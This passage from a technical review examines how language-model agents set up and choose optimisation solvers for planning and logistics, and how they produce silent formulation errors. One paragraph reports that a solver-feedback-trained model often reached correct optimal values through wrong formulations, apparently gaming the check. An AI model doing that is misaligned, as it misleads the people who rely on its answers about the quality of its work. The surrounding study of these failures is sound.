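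Consultants wrote the tools, which fall into five groups. Some look up facts in the plan, some compare two plans, and some draw tables and charts. What-if tools change the data, for example to show the effect of receiving 100 kg of natural rubber on a certain date. Why-not tools change the formulation, as when a planner wants to use only the Vancouver plant. Each tool has a contract with a description, sample questions, an answer template, the function to call, and input and output specifications.

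When a message arrives, a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, first decides whether it is a planning request or just conversation. For a planning request, another model turns the text into a list of numbers, q, that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for each tool's description and sample questions, giving a list t for every tool. SmartAPS picks the tool with the smallest value of

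```
distance = (q1 - t1)² + (q2 - t2)² + (q3 - t3)² + ...
```

Mistral then extracts the tool's arguments from the conversation. If an argument is missing and Mistral can't infer it, SmartAPS asks the user for it and also checks that it has found the right tool. The tool runs, often by calling Huawei's own solver, and returns a terse result such as "5 hours extra delay", which Mistral expands into a sentence about the order.

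So the language model makes very few decisions, and a model with seven billion parameters can handle them. A company could run a model that small on its own machines and keep even the conversation private, though Yu and colleagues used a hosted service.

Yu and colleagues' evaluation of SmartAPS is thin. They give no measured task times and don't compare the system with an agent that writes its own code. Huawei's planners tried it in a realistic production-planning setting and said it helped them find the causes of delayed orders. They thought it could cut some analyses from one or two days, mostly spent waiting for consultants, to a few hours.

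### Agents that only collect the inputs

*Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a network-planning system built for a retailer, in which agents fill in the settings of a fixed formulation. Goods take 14 to 20 weeks to arrive from overseas, so the retailer moves stock between its American distribution centres when one runs short. A mixed-integer program, solved with SCIP, rewards safety stock, penalises shortages and charges for transfers. It forbids transfers that are below a minimum quantity or that fall in weeks too soon for the plan to change. One agent interprets the planner's request, a second edits the settings file, and a third runs the solver and explains the result. An agent can change a forecast or a minimum quantity, but it can't rewrite the rule that carries stock over from one week to the next.

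Venkatachalam tested the system on one scenario, with an artificial shortage at one of five centres. The plan moved 294 units for a modelled saving of $394,734, or about $1,343 per unit. That saving depends heavily on the penalty the formulation sets for running out of stock. An analyst running the same program by hand would have found the same saving, so the figure doesn't measure how well the agents perform. Venkatachalam also doesn't test how often they interpret requests correctly.

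The explanation of the plan is also puzzling. Without transfers, the centre's projected stock falls to 1,141 units below zero, yet the language models' summaries describe the transfers as making it positive. An extra 294 units could not do that alone. The two figures may count different things, but an expert's formulation doesn't guarantee that the agent will explain its results well.

In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) put more effort into getting the inputs right. Their system helps small shops decide when to reorder and how much. An agent running on GPT-5-mini keeps a table of 12 parameters, including the pattern of demand, storage and ordering costs, delivery time and maximum stock. After each reply from the manager, it fills in what it has learnt, marks contradictions and asks about whatever is missing. The owner of a bike repair shop first said that customers who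 found an item out of stock would go elsewhere, then that some would wait. The agent pointed out the conflict and made him choose. Optimisation starts only when the table is complete and consistent.

Two algorithms then compete. One tests many versions of an (s, S) policy, under which the shop orders whenever its stock, including goods on the way, falls to s, and orders enough to bring it back up to S. The other trains a neural network to choose order quantities. The system prefers the policy with the lower score:

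```
score = expected cost + exp(-λ) × standard deviation of cost
```

The agent collects the manager's tolerance for risk, which sets λ between -10 and 10, and a formula then chooses the policy. Suppose one policy costs 1,000 on average with a standard deviation of 50, and another costs 960 with a standard deviation of 120. At λ = 0, the formula adds the average and the standard deviation, so the policies score 1,050 and 1,080 and the steadier one is chosen for its lower score. At λ = 10, the standard deviation has almost no weight, so the policy with the lower average cost is chosen.

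Duan and colleagues tested the system on 70 invented businesses. A language model trained on conversations with 66 people played the manager and gave vague and inconsistent answers. The system's policies cost 32.1% less on average than those of GPT-4o, which talked separately to the simulated manager and had no solver. They were cheaper in 68 of the 70 cases. For the bike shop, GPT-4o recommended reordering when stock fell to 89, although the shop could hold only 80. Giving GPT-4o the exact parameters corrected that error but didn't significantly reduce its costs overall.

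Duan and colleagues conclude from this that the weakness is in calculation and that larger models alone won't fix it. The experiment supports the first point for GPT-4o, which was already an old model when they published in January. But GPT-4o couldn't run code in this test. The coding agents of the previous section could write their own search over s and S, so the result is a good argument for using a solver but a much weaker one for letting only experts set it up.

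*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) includes two ways of dividing the work between a language model and a standard ordering rule. In one, the model supplies the rule's inputs. In the other, the rule recommends a quantity and the model may override it. An override could help if the model has information about a festival that past sales don't reflect, but allowing overrides gives the model back the freedom that expert-built tools are meant to remove.

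### Solvers offered as tools

Companies that sell solvers now offer them directly to agents, but their products confine the agent to very different degrees. The server that ojAlgo announced in November has three tools. The solve tool accepts linear and quadratic formulations, with or without whole-number variables. The translate tool converts a formulation between three file formats. The environment tool lists the size and time limits and the available solvers, so an agent can check them before it submits anything.

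The corrective error messages spare the agent from guessing at the grammar of the format, but they only help if the text is invalid. In ojAlgo's example, a workshop earns 45 on a chair and 80 on a table. A chair takes two machine hours and a table five, there are 400 hours, and the shop can sell at most 100 chairs and 40 tables. The best plan makes 100 chairs and 40 tables, for a profit of 7,700. If the agent swapped the hours and wrote

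```
machine_hours: 5 chairs + 2 tables <= 400
```

the server would accept it and return "OPTIMAL" with 64 chairs, 40 tables and a profit of 6,080. With an expert-built production tool, the hours would come from the workshop's records.

Privacy also suffers, because the agent has to see the figures to write them into the formulation. ojAlgo tells users not to send anything confidential to its free public server. A company can run the service in its own cloud, but the language model will still have seen the figures.

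In July, Gurobi (2026) launched its Intelligence Hub, which offers three agents, including Gurobot, which answers support questions and writes and runs sample code. Explainer, the closest of the three to the approach in this section, runs Gurobi's own routines on an existing formulation through scripts that the company's specialists wrote. These scripts can find conflicting constraints, work out which to relax, or show how far a cost or limit can move before the solution changes qualitatively. Users can attach business documents to help the agent judge which changes are realistic.

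Modeler is more like the systems in the previous section. It agrees on a specification with the user, writes the formulation and a set of tests, runs them and revises the code. If the specification, code and tests contradict one another, it stops and tells the user. Gurobi (2026), in its manual of 9 November, lists Modeler as generally available since October and Explainer as still experimental. The agents run code in a sealed environment with no internet access, for at most 60 seconds per command. The basic plan allows up to 2,000 variables and 2,000 constraints. Parts of what the user submits go to a language model in Gurobi's cloud. The company tells users to verify the output themselves.

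Other agents can call these three through an MCP server, which is also experimental. Gurobi's *MCP Server* page explains that the server runs on the user's machine and can read only the one folder the user chooses. Large files go straight from that folder to Gurobi, without passing through the user's assistant. The server launched with only Gurobot and Explainer but now includes Modeler. An assistant that calls Modeler is asking a second agent to write the formulation, so a company that limits its assistant to "Gurobi's tools" may still get answers based on a formulation that no expert wrote.

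### Requests outside the menu

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SmartAPS can't answer requests its tools don't cover, and that experts have to create any new tools. Huawei built the system to make planners less dependent on consultants, but a planner whose question needs a new tool still has to wait for an expert to build it. The paper's abstract mentions a module that proposes new tools for a person to review, but its list of limitations leaves the automatic creation of advanced tools to future research.

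Answering with the wrong tool, as plan_shipments would in the famine problem, is worse than refusing, because a planner at least knows when her request has been refused. The distance rule in SmartAPS makes this mistake easy, because some tool is always nearest, even if none is suitable. Suppose a planner asks what happens if Monday's delivery of 100 kg of rubber comes on Friday instead. The nearest tool might be the one that adds a delivery. The request contains a material, an amount and a date, so no argument is missing and nothing prompts the system to ask a question. The tool adds 100 kg on Friday without removing Monday's delivery, and the new plan uses rubber that the factory will never receive.

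How often this happens is unknown. Neither Microsoft's nor Huawei's researchers report what share of planners' requests fell outside the menu, or how many of those went to the wrong tool. Yu and colleagues tested retrieval on 150 questions, but only with questions meant for tools in the catalogue. The nearest figure is OptiGuide's drop from 93% to 84% on unfamiliar types of question. That measures a milder problem, because GPT-4 could still write new code for those questions, which an agent with a fixed menu can't do.

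Even when the right tool exists, the nearest match can be wrong. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar retrieval method on 121 general-purpose tools, not solvers. The first tool retrieved was right 92.1% of the time, and the right tool was among the first three 97.1% of the time. A system that ran the first match would choose wrongly for about one request in 13. The paper also cites the higher precision of short lists to conclude that agents call tools more accurately when they see fewer of them. This is weak evidence, because if only one tool is right, a list of three can't be more than a third correct.

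A designer could reduce the danger by showing the language model the three nearest tools and a fourth option, "none of these", which sends the request to a person. The company could then count how often the model chose the fourth option to get a first estimate of how much its menu leaves out, and its analysts could use those requests to decide what to build next. Microsoft's gradual expansion works in roughly this way, but Microsoft has analysts who can build the new tools.

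A charity or a corner shop would have to rely on tools made for many customers. Duan and colleagues offer something like that for inventory, where shops' problems are fairly similar. They mention that minimum orders, case sizes and delivery schedules matter to real shops, but their 12-row table has no place for any of them. Once the 12 rows are full, the system stops asking questions and starts optimising. A baker who explained that her flour comes only on Tuesdays could still get a policy that counts on a Friday delivery, unless the agent that presents the policy noticed the problem.

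## Whether a language model picks the right solver

An agent that builds its own method picks a solver using what its language model learnt in training, while an expert who builds a tool relies on experience. The third camp prefers to measure how solvers perform, and its case is strongest for a distributor that plans much the same deliveries every day. As long as next month resembles last month, the solver that found the cheapest routes on a hundred past days will probably keep doing so, and the opinion of a model or an expert seems unlikely to improve the choice.

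Solvers also differ widely in performance. In *Large Language Models for Solver Selection*, a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, Rossetto (2026) scored about 20 solvers on 100 instances from the 2025 MiniZinc Challenge, an annual contest for constraint solvers. CP-SAT did best, with 77.0 points out of a possible 100. Gurobi earned 55.4 and CBC, a free mixed-integer solver, earned 22.6. The contest's problems are written in a constraint-programming language that suits Gurobi poorly, so Gurobi might well win on depot location, which is another reason for a company to test solvers on its own problems. CP-SAT wasn't the best solver on every instance, and choosing the best one each time would have earned 89.0.

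### Choosing from records

In 1976 John Rice formulated the task of choosing an algorithm in a way that researchers still use. According to *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025), Rice described each problem instance by a list of measurable characteristics and scored each algorithm on that instance. The task is then to learn which characteristics go with which best-scoring algorithm. For deliveries, the list might include the number of stops, the width of the delivery windows and how full the vans are.

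A trained selector is a program that has learnt from past problems which solver to use. To build one, the company runs every solver on several hundred past days, records the costs, computes the characteristics of each day and fits a statistical model that predicts which solver will find the lowest-cost solution. For example, CP-SAT might do best on days with tight delivery windows, and guided local search on days with very many stops. Each morning the selector computes the new day's characteristics and starts the solver that the model predicts will do best. For problems written in the MiniZinc language, the tool mzn2feat computes 155 characteristics automatically. It gets 144 of them from the text of the problem, such as the number of constraints of each type, and 11 from a two-second trial run of one solver.

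A selector is worth having only if it beats the single best solver, the one that does best on average over all the instances, because a company can always use that solver without selecting anything. The upper limit is the virtual best solver, an imaginary selector that picks the winner every time. The closed gap measures how far a selector gets from the single best solver towards the virtual best. For a score where higher is better, it is

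```
closed gap = (selector - single best) / (virtual best - single best)
```

Suppose two solvers, P and Q, earn these scores on four days, and a selector picks P, Q, Q and P.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Solver Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Virtual best | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Selector | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

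P is the single best solver, so the closed gap is (3.1 - 2.8) / (3.3 - 2.8) = 0.6. The selector picked the winner on three days out of four. Always using P would do the same but close none of the gap, because P does so badly on day 3. Counting correct picks can therefore be misleading. Always using Q gives a closed gap of -0.4, and a negative figure means the company would do better without the selector.

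A company with enough processors can run several solvers at once and keep the best plan when time runs out, instead of predicting which solver will do best. If every solver gets its own machine, the result equals the virtual best solver's. For a routing problem with six candidate solvers and an hour to run them, using six machines may cost less than paying an analyst to build a selector.

### A language model and 20 solvers

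Rossetto tested whether a language model could do the selector's job with no training on solver results. The 100 instances come from 20 problems, with five sets of data for each. The problems range from production scheduling to a solitaire card game. A solver gets 1 point for an instance if it proves its answer within 20 minutes and 0 if it finds nothing. If it finds a plan without a proof, it gets between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on how the plan compares with the other solvers' plans. For example, if the solvers' plans range in cost from 40 to 50, a plan costing 45 gets 0.5.

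The language model received a problem and a list of solvers, and had to name the best three in order without trying any of them first. After an initial round with 18 models, Rossetto kept five and did most of the work with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The table shows how gpt-oss-120b's first choices scored with different inputs. The closed gaps are calculated from scores of 76.964 for CP-SAT and 89.0 for the virtual best solver.

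| What gpt-oss-120b received | Score | Closed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in MiniZinc, with long lists of data cut short | 74.5 | -0.21 |
| The same, plus a short description of the problem | 70.7 | -0.52 |
| The same, plus descriptions of the solvers instead | 71.0 | -0.50 |
| The same, plus both kinds of description | 77.3 | 0.02 |
| Numerical characteristics from mzn2feat only | 73.6 | -0.28 |
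| Characteristics and solver descriptions | 75.4 | -0.13 |
| The same, with the output's randomness set to 0.3 | 78.0 | 0.09 |
| Characteristics, MiniZinc text, data and both descriptions | 54.2 | -1.89 |

More information often made the choice of solver worse. Rossetto suspects that long prompts distract the model from the relevant details, which fits the sharp drop in the last row. If so, an agent that reads a company's whole order file before choosing a solver may choose worse than one that reads a page of summary figures.

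Four of the roughly 40 set-ups that Rossetto tried with gpt-oss-120b beat CP-SAT, one of them by less than a hundredth of a point. The largest lead was 1.1 points, which probably overstates the model's advantage because it is the best of some 40 attempts on the same 100 instances. With the winning inputs, the score ranged from 74.5 to 78.0 when only the randomness setting changed, so a lead of 1.1 could easily be luck. When given the solver descriptions, two versions of another model, Kimi K2, matched CP-SAT's score exactly because they picked CP-SAT for every instance, which one line of ordinary code could also do.

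CP-SAT was so dominant that a model could score well by always choosing that well-known solver. To make the choice matter, Rossetto removed the solvers that had proved the most answers optimal and those that had proved the fewest. The best of the remaining twelve, a version of the open-source solver Choco, scored 60.8, against 83.85 for the virtual best. A selector could now gain up to 23 points over the best single solver, instead of 12.

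On this set gpt-oss-120b earned at most 55.8, a closed gap of -0.215. The thesis gives -0.190, which doesn't follow from its own scores. Four of the 12 solvers would each have scored higher than the model if used for every instance. Picking at random would have earned 47.9 on average, so the model chose better than chance. Part of its shortfall came from choosing CP Optimizer, an IBM product that ranks sixth of the 12, for a large share of the instances.

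Rossetto also built a program that turns a problem into a standard plain-English description and hides the features that would let a model recognise a well-known puzzle. With these descriptions, gpt-oss-120b reached only 52.8. GPT-5.2, a stronger model from December 2025, scored 51.5, a closed gap of -0.40. The comparison is rough because Rossetto had to query GPT-5.2 by hand, and so gave it one instance of each problem and counted its answer for all five.

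The models did better when all three of their suggestions counted. Running GPT-5.2's three picks from the restricted set in parallel and keeping the best result would have scored 76.6, closing 69% of the gap. But this takes three processors, and Rossetto doesn't report what a fixed set of three good solvers would score. On the full set, giving CP-SAT several processor threads worked better than running any model's three picks. CP-SAT scored 88.1 by itself, while the best trio scored 84.4. With several threads, CP-SAT runs different search strategies side by side and shares what they find, so it already works much like a parallel portfolio.

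Rossetto concludes that language models can't yet compete with specialised methods for choosing solvers. That may be right, but the tests compare the models only with individual solvers, not with a trained selector. The tests show that a company that ran the whole set of solvers once and kept the best one would have done about as well as the best language-model set-up on the full set, and better on the restricted one.

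### Familiar names

In the swapped-description test, each solver kept its name but received another solver's description. CP-SAT had the description of Atlantis, which earned 1.5 points across all 100 instances. A model that read the descriptions should have avoided CP-SAT, but in five set-ups gpt-oss-120b still made it the first choice for 56 to 78 instances.

These counts are better evidence than the thesis's scores for the same test. Rossetto says each pick earned the score of the solver whose description it carried. In one set-up the model named CP-SAT 62 times, and those picks could have earned no more than Atlantis's 1.5 points in total. The other 38 picks could have earned at most 38 points, so the score should be no higher than 39.5, but the thesis prints 60.5. The conversion back to real solvers seems to have gone wrong, but the counts don't depend on it.

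Rossetto then replaced the names with single letters and restored the right descriptions. The scores hardly changed, and one set-up reached 77.4, slightly above CP-SAT, so the model can work from descriptions without names. Nearly all its first choices were still CP-SAT or Chuffed, the two strongest solvers. Chuffed's description calls it "high-performance" and mentions its technique, lazy clause generation, so the praise may have influenced the model's choice, or the model may have recognised the solver without its name.

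The swapped test is rather worrying for anyone who relies on tool descriptions to guide an agent. If a company has tuned a routing solver for its own vans and given it an in-house name, the agent may choose OR-Tools instead, however good the in-house solver's description is. The designer could give all the tools neutral names, which is easy to try.

GPT-5.2's explanations for its choices were fluent and often sensible. It sorted solvers into the right families and identified the kinds of constraint in a problem. On a tower-building instance, it picked the solver that turned out best and gave sound reasons. On another instance, it identified mostly weighted sums and one rule that 135 values must all differ, and recommended three mixed-integer solvers, CPLEX, Gurobi and SCIP. None of the three found any plan in 20 minutes, while the constraint-programming solvers that GPT-5.2 had not recommended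 found the best plans. A dispatcher would have had no reason to doubt the explanation, and many analysts would probably have agreed with it.

### Choosing the settings as well

Mashak and Schrum (2026), in *Agentic Optimization*, object that measured performance can't guide the choice of solver for a new problem, which has no records. Collecting records could use up all the available computing time if every trial needs a long simulation. They let an agent choose the solver instead. Their tests, published in November, were on engineering problems, not logistics, and included designing the side structure of a car and running a power grid.

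Each task has several objectives, so the answer is a set of trade-offs instead of a single best design. The agent chose among four evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of designs, combine and alter them to make new ones, and carry the better ones into the next generation. In each tool call, it specified an algorithm, a population size, a share of the remaining budget and a way of treating designs that break a constraint. The harness rejected any call with an unlisted algorithm or a value out of range. After each run, the agent saw the results and could continue or switch algorithms.

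Mashak and Schrum compared the agents with each algorithm running alone on standard settings, with the same number of trial designs. They measured hypervolume, which is the share of possible outcomes that the designs improve on, and how far the designs fell short of the best known trade-offs. Over the four main tasks combined, agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.5 122B did at least as well as every fixed algorithm on both measures, and better on at least one. The table lists the agents that significantly beat the best fixed algorithm on hypervolume.

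| Task | Best fixed algorithm | Agents that beat it | What those agents ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car side impact | SMS-EMOA | Qwen | SMS-EMOA only |
| Mechanical actuator | AGE-MOEA-II | GPT | NSGA-II or AGE-MOEA-II |
| Rocket injector | SMS-EMOA | GPT, DeepSeek | GPT: NSGA-II or AGE-MOEA-II; DeepSeek: a mixture |
| Power grid | SMS-EMOA | Qwen | SMS-EMOA only |

Qwen twice beat SMS-EMOA on standard settings while running only SMS-EMOA itself. On the rocket injector, GPT won with two algorithms that do worse than SMS-EMOA on standard settings. The gains must therefore come at least partly from the settings. Mashak and Schrum think population size is the most likely cause. The fixed algorithms used a population of 100 designs on these tasks, while Qwen usually used 50. With a limit of 5,000 trial designs, the smaller population allows 100 generations instead of 50.

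An analyst could also have tried a population of 50. Mashak and Schrum acknowledge that, because nobody tuned the fixed algorithms, the experiment can't show whether the agent did better by choosing the right algorithm or by using better settings. But untuned settings are the realistic alternative for a planner without an analyst, and the agent chose better ones without any extra trials. Routing solvers also have settings like these, such as the rule for building the first routes and the metaheuristic that improves them. An agent might gain more by adjusting those than by changing solver, but these experiments don't test that.

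The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed a pattern much like the one in Bologna. Claude used NSGA-II in every run on the four main tasks, and Gemini used it in nearly every run on three of them, usually before switching to another algorithm. NSGA-II is the conventional choice in engineering, but it wasn't the best fixed algorithm on any of the four tasks. Mashak and Schrum attribute the models' preference for it to the engineering literature, where it appears far more often than its rivals. Both agents still did better overall than three of the four fixed algorithms, and only SMS-EMOA beat them.

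Switching algorithms part-way through a run also had the drawback of dividing the budget between searches. GPT chose one algorithm per run and kept to it, while Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek typically launched two or three separate searches. Gemini produced the best single run on the power grid, but its typical run there was worse than SMS-EMOA's. A planner who has time for only one run before the vans leave needs a good typical result. DeepSeek switched on every task and still finished among the top three, so switching isn't always a mistake.

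On a fifth task, designing a drug molecule, the starting point mattered more than the algorithm or the model. Every run that began from known active compounds beat every run that began from generic ones. The closest equivalent in logistics is to give the solver yesterday's routes to improve. Many solvers allow this, but an agent could easily omit it.

Agents appear to do better in these tests than in Rossetto's, but the tests differ in too many ways to say why. Mashak and Schrum's models are newer, chose from four algorithms instead of about 20, and could change settings and learn from results. Each agent had only ten runs per task, compared with 30 for each fixed algorithm. The four main tasks also involve adjusting continuous quantities, such as thicknesses and power levels, rather than ordering stops as in routing.

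### What a model's internal states contain

A language model may hold useful information about a problem and still give a poor answer when asked. Da Ros and colleagues looked for such information in five downloadable models, including the gpt-oss-120b that Rossetto used. They gave each model the text of instances of four problems: packing items into bins, scheduling jobs on machines, colouring graphs and filling a knapsack. They recorded the numbers in the model's last layer as it processed the text and trained ordinary classifiers to predict the winning algorithm from those numbers, rather than asking the model which algorithm was best. They then trained the same kinds of classifier on characteristics that researchers had designed by hand for each problem.

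The two sources of information worked about equally well. The only significant difference was on bin packing, where the model's internal numbers gave 4.1 percentage points more correct predictions. The language model's size, which ranged from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, made no clear difference. Accuracy was highest on job-shop scheduling, the problem most like scheduling a loading dock, even though it had 12 candidate algorithms.

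The models did much worse when Da Ros and colleagues asked them directly for facts about an instance. They could copy a number stated in the text, such as the number of jobs, but were unreliable on anything they had to calculate, such as an average duration. The gpt-oss models often declined to answer, and the Llama models tended to give a wrong number.

The classifiers learnt which algorithm wins from measured results, and the model's own stated choice played no part. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model's choice can be trusted, even though the model contains relevant information. Averaged over problems and models, the best type of classifier was only about four percentage points more accurate than a rule that always names the most frequent winner, and accuracy doesn't measure how much worse a wrong pick performs. The method looks most useful for a problem that has records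 but no hand-designed list of characteristics. Where such a list exists, an ordinary processor can compute simple characteristics like these in milliseconds or less, so there is little reason to involve a language model.

### How agents' methods differ from experts'

Choosing a method for a large problem involves choosing a solver and deciding whether to give it the whole problem, split the problem into parts or build a plan by simple rules. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these decisions on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects. Experts had already solved the tasks for clients, and 11 language models attempted them in October's tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues labelled the method in each final program, and one program could have several labels.

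| Method in the final program | Agents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose solver | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| Greedy or other simple rules | 29.6% | 19.4% |
| Listing and comparing all candidates | 12.3% | 3.2% |
| Splitting the problem into parts | 23.2% | 41.9% |
| Narrowing the search with bounds or similar limits | 27.3% | 45.2% |
| Rewriting the problem in a more compact form | 13.2% | 6.5% |

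The experts' 3.2% is one of 31 tasks and their 41.9% is 13, so the smaller differences mean little. The larger ones are consistent with each other. Experts nearly always used a solver and often prepared the problem for it, for example by planning one week at a time or ruling out plans that couldn't be the best. Agents more often wrote something direct that worked on the data they were given.

A program that lists every candidate would pass if the harness tested it on a small region, but fail when the company used it for the whole country. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of 20 stores for one van, which a program can compare in a moment, but about 2.5 billion ways to choose five of 200. Wang and colleagues note that some experts used methods with adjustable search effort, which gives them a way to cope with larger problems.

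Experts also replaced the client's objective with a stand-in during part of the work more often than agents did (38.7% of tasks, against 26.4%). An expert who plans deliveries a day at a time might favour daily plans that leave stock in useful places, although the client cares only about the month's total cost. Ten of the 12 expert programs that used a stand-in also called a general-purpose solver. Designing a stand-in requires knowing what a good plan looks like half-way through, which an agent is less likely to learn from a written request.

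Wang and colleagues point out that how often a model uses a method is not a measure of quality. Grok 4.6 came closest to the experts in splitting problems, at 35.5%, and had the best overall score in the main comparison. But GLM-5.3-Flash came closest in narrowing the search, at 41.9%, and its overall score was among the lowest. The table can't show whether an agent that copied the experts' habits would produce better plans. It does suggest that a company should compare ways of splitting the problem as well as solvers, and an analyst may have to propose some of those ways.

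### When prior knowledge is enough

For a problem as small as the two-depot case, the model's first choice will usually do. For a one-off decision, such as where to put a new depot, there are no records and little reason to collect them. The model can pick a solver family and try two or three candidates for ten minutes each. A bad pick is also fairly easy to notice here, because a mixed-integer solver reports its optimality gap. If the gap is still 30% after an hour, the agent should try another formulation or solver.

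Routing heuristics give no warning when another solver could have found routes 5% cheaper, so nobody would notice. Companies also solve routing problems every day, which makes comparing solvers most useful and easiest to arrange for routing. Running six solvers on 100 past days, at 20 minutes per run, takes 200 hours of computing, or 20 hours on ten machines. An agent can do most of the work, since it only has to launch the runs and collect the results in a table.

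Before training a selector, the company should compare the single best solver in that table with the virtual best, which is the result of using the best solver for each day. If the single best solver's routes cost 10,000 a day on average and the virtual best's cost 9,950, a perfect selector would save half a percent, and a real one would save less. The company should then use the single best solver every day. If the virtual best's routes cost 9,000, the simplest way to get much of the saving is to run the two or three strongest solvers in parallel and keep the cheapest routes. A trained selector makes sense when there are too few processors for that and enough past days to train and test it on separate days.

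The records also go out of date. A new version of a solver, a second depot or a switch to electric vans could change which solver performs best, so the company has to repeat the test from time to time. A language model might help decide when, because it can read the announcement about the vans, which wouldn't appear in a table of past results. If one solver performs best on 95 days out of 100 in the new test, the harness can offer the agent only that solver.

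## Wrong inputs that still produce an answer

Even the best solver for a company's deliveries can produce a bad plan, because it works on whatever the agent passes to it. In the two-depot case, the agent passes 11 figures for stock, orders and freight rates. Some mistakes stop the run with an error message. Others, called silent errors, let the run finish normally and produce a plan based on the wrong inputs.

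*SemOPT* (2026) separates errors that execution or the solver exposes from those that neither exposes. A crash or an "infeasible" status counts as exposure, because the agent learns that something may be wrong. The same mistake can be exposed or not, depending on how strict the tool is. The table gives an example of each main kind from the two-depot case.

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
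| Malformed call | The agent sends B's stock as the word "forty" | The harness rejects the call |
| Invented parameter | The agent adds a limit on stores per truck, which plan_shipments doesn't support | A strict tool rejects the call; a lenient one ignores the limit and returns a plan |
| Wrong units | B's freight rates are in cents and A's in euros | "Optimal" at 10,195 |
| Wrong time limit | The agent means 60 minutes and passes 60 seconds | No effect here; a large problem stops early with a worse plan |
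| Misaligned data | The two stock figures change places | "Optimal" at 280 |
| Missing or reversed constraint | The agent leaves out store 3 | "Optimal" at 155 |
| Wrong objective | The agent maximises the cost | "Optimal" at 365 |
| Misread output | The agent says the ten spare pallets are at B | A correct plan with a wrong report |

A planner would probably notice the total of 10,195. The plan actually costs 295, because the solver avoided B's seemingly expensive pallets wherever it could. If all six rates were in cents, the plan would be right and only the total would be wrong.

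### Three "optimal" answers

Suppose an agent swaps the two depots' capacities:

```
 depot_A: a1 + a2 + a3 <= 40
 depot_B: b1 + b2 + b3 <= 30
```

The cheapest plan takes 40 pallets from B, but ten of them now have to come from A. Supplying a pallet from A instead of B costs 3 extra for store 2 and 2 extra for store 3. The solver therefore switches ten of store 3's pallets to A, and the total cost rises from 260 to 280.

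In the second error, the agent writes each store's demand as a maximum:

```
 store_1: a1 + b1 <= 20
 store_2: a2 + b2 <= 25
 store_3: a3 + b3 <= 15
```

The cheapest way to send at most 20 pallets is to send none, so the solver returns "optimal" with a plan that ships nothing and costs 0. The limit may still look reasonable, since no store wants more than it ordered. In the third error, the agent drops the store_3 line. The solver again returns "optimal", with a plan that supplies only the other two stores at a cost of 80 + 75 = 155.

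A simple program can test all three plans against the original stocks and orders. It rejects the second because no store gets anything, and the third because store 3 gets nothing. The first plan passes because it takes 30 pallets from A, which is all A really has, and 30 of B's 40, and fills every store's order. Its recalculated cost is 280, which matches the solver's figure. The company can use this plan, but it pays 20 more than necessary.

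Whether this check catches a swap depends on the day's orders. If store 3 had ordered 16 pallets, the swapped formulation would have taken 31 from A, one more than A holds, and the check would have caught the swap. If store 3 had ordered only five, the swap would have made no difference, because B would have needed to supply 30.

A wrong objective is even harder to catch this way. The plan costing 365 satisfies every constraint because the agent wrote them all correctly. To find either mistake, somebody has to compare the agent's inputs with the original request or solve the problem independently.

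### Right answers from wrong formulations

Researchers usually count a formulation as correct if its optimal value matches a reference answer. On the day when store 3 orders five pallets, the swapped formulation would pass that test. *ORGEval* (2025) gives a similar example from car production. With a capacity of 80 and a demand limit of 40, the correct formulation and one with an extra, wrong constraint both give an answer of 40 SUVs.

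*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen models each attempted 484 problems, and operations-research experts inspected every formulation and program. The models got the optimal value right in 4,788 cases, but the formulation or code was wrong in 580 (12%) of them. For example, a formulation might allow fractions of a truck and still give the right value if the best answer happens to use whole trucks. The table shows seven of the models.

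| Model | Right optimal value | Share of those with a wrong formulation or code |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.9% | 24.5% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 20.4% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 31.1% |

Researchers trained the last two models specifically for optimisation. SIRL produced the most correct values of the 13 models, but a fifth of those values came from a wrong formulation or program. Its training used feedback from solvers, which may have taught it to reach the correct value by any method that worked on the data at hand.

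The experts' study left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the problems were too easy for them to make many errors. Nearly half of the 484 problems come from a collection of easy linear programs. The 12% figure therefore probably overstates the risk with the best current models on simple problems, and is weak evidence about hard ones. The risk matters most to a company that saves and reuses a formulation, because the hidden mistake is then applied to new data every day.

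The mathematics that an agent shows a planner may also differ from the code it runs. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (Zhang, 2025), an undergraduate dissertation, presents an example as one that DeepSeek-R1 solved correctly. A family must take at least three of its six children on a trip, including the youngest, at the lowest cost. The code includes the minimum of three and gives the correct cost, 3,050. The written mathematics omits that minimum, so the family would take only the youngest, for 1,500. The code also makes one child's place depend on another's, a rule missing from the request as printed, but this doesn't affect the answer here.

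Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, used a logic solver to test whether the mathematics and the code permit the same plans and rank them in the same order. In October they reported results for 18,204 outputs from language models of six sizes. The test confirmed a match in 43.2% of the outputs, and only 25.2% had both a match and a correct answer. However, it proved a difference in only 1,905, about a tenth. In most of the rest, the test presumably couldn't decide or had nothing usable to compare. A match also doesn't rule out a requirement missing from both the mathematics and the code.

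### Where formulations go wrong in logistics

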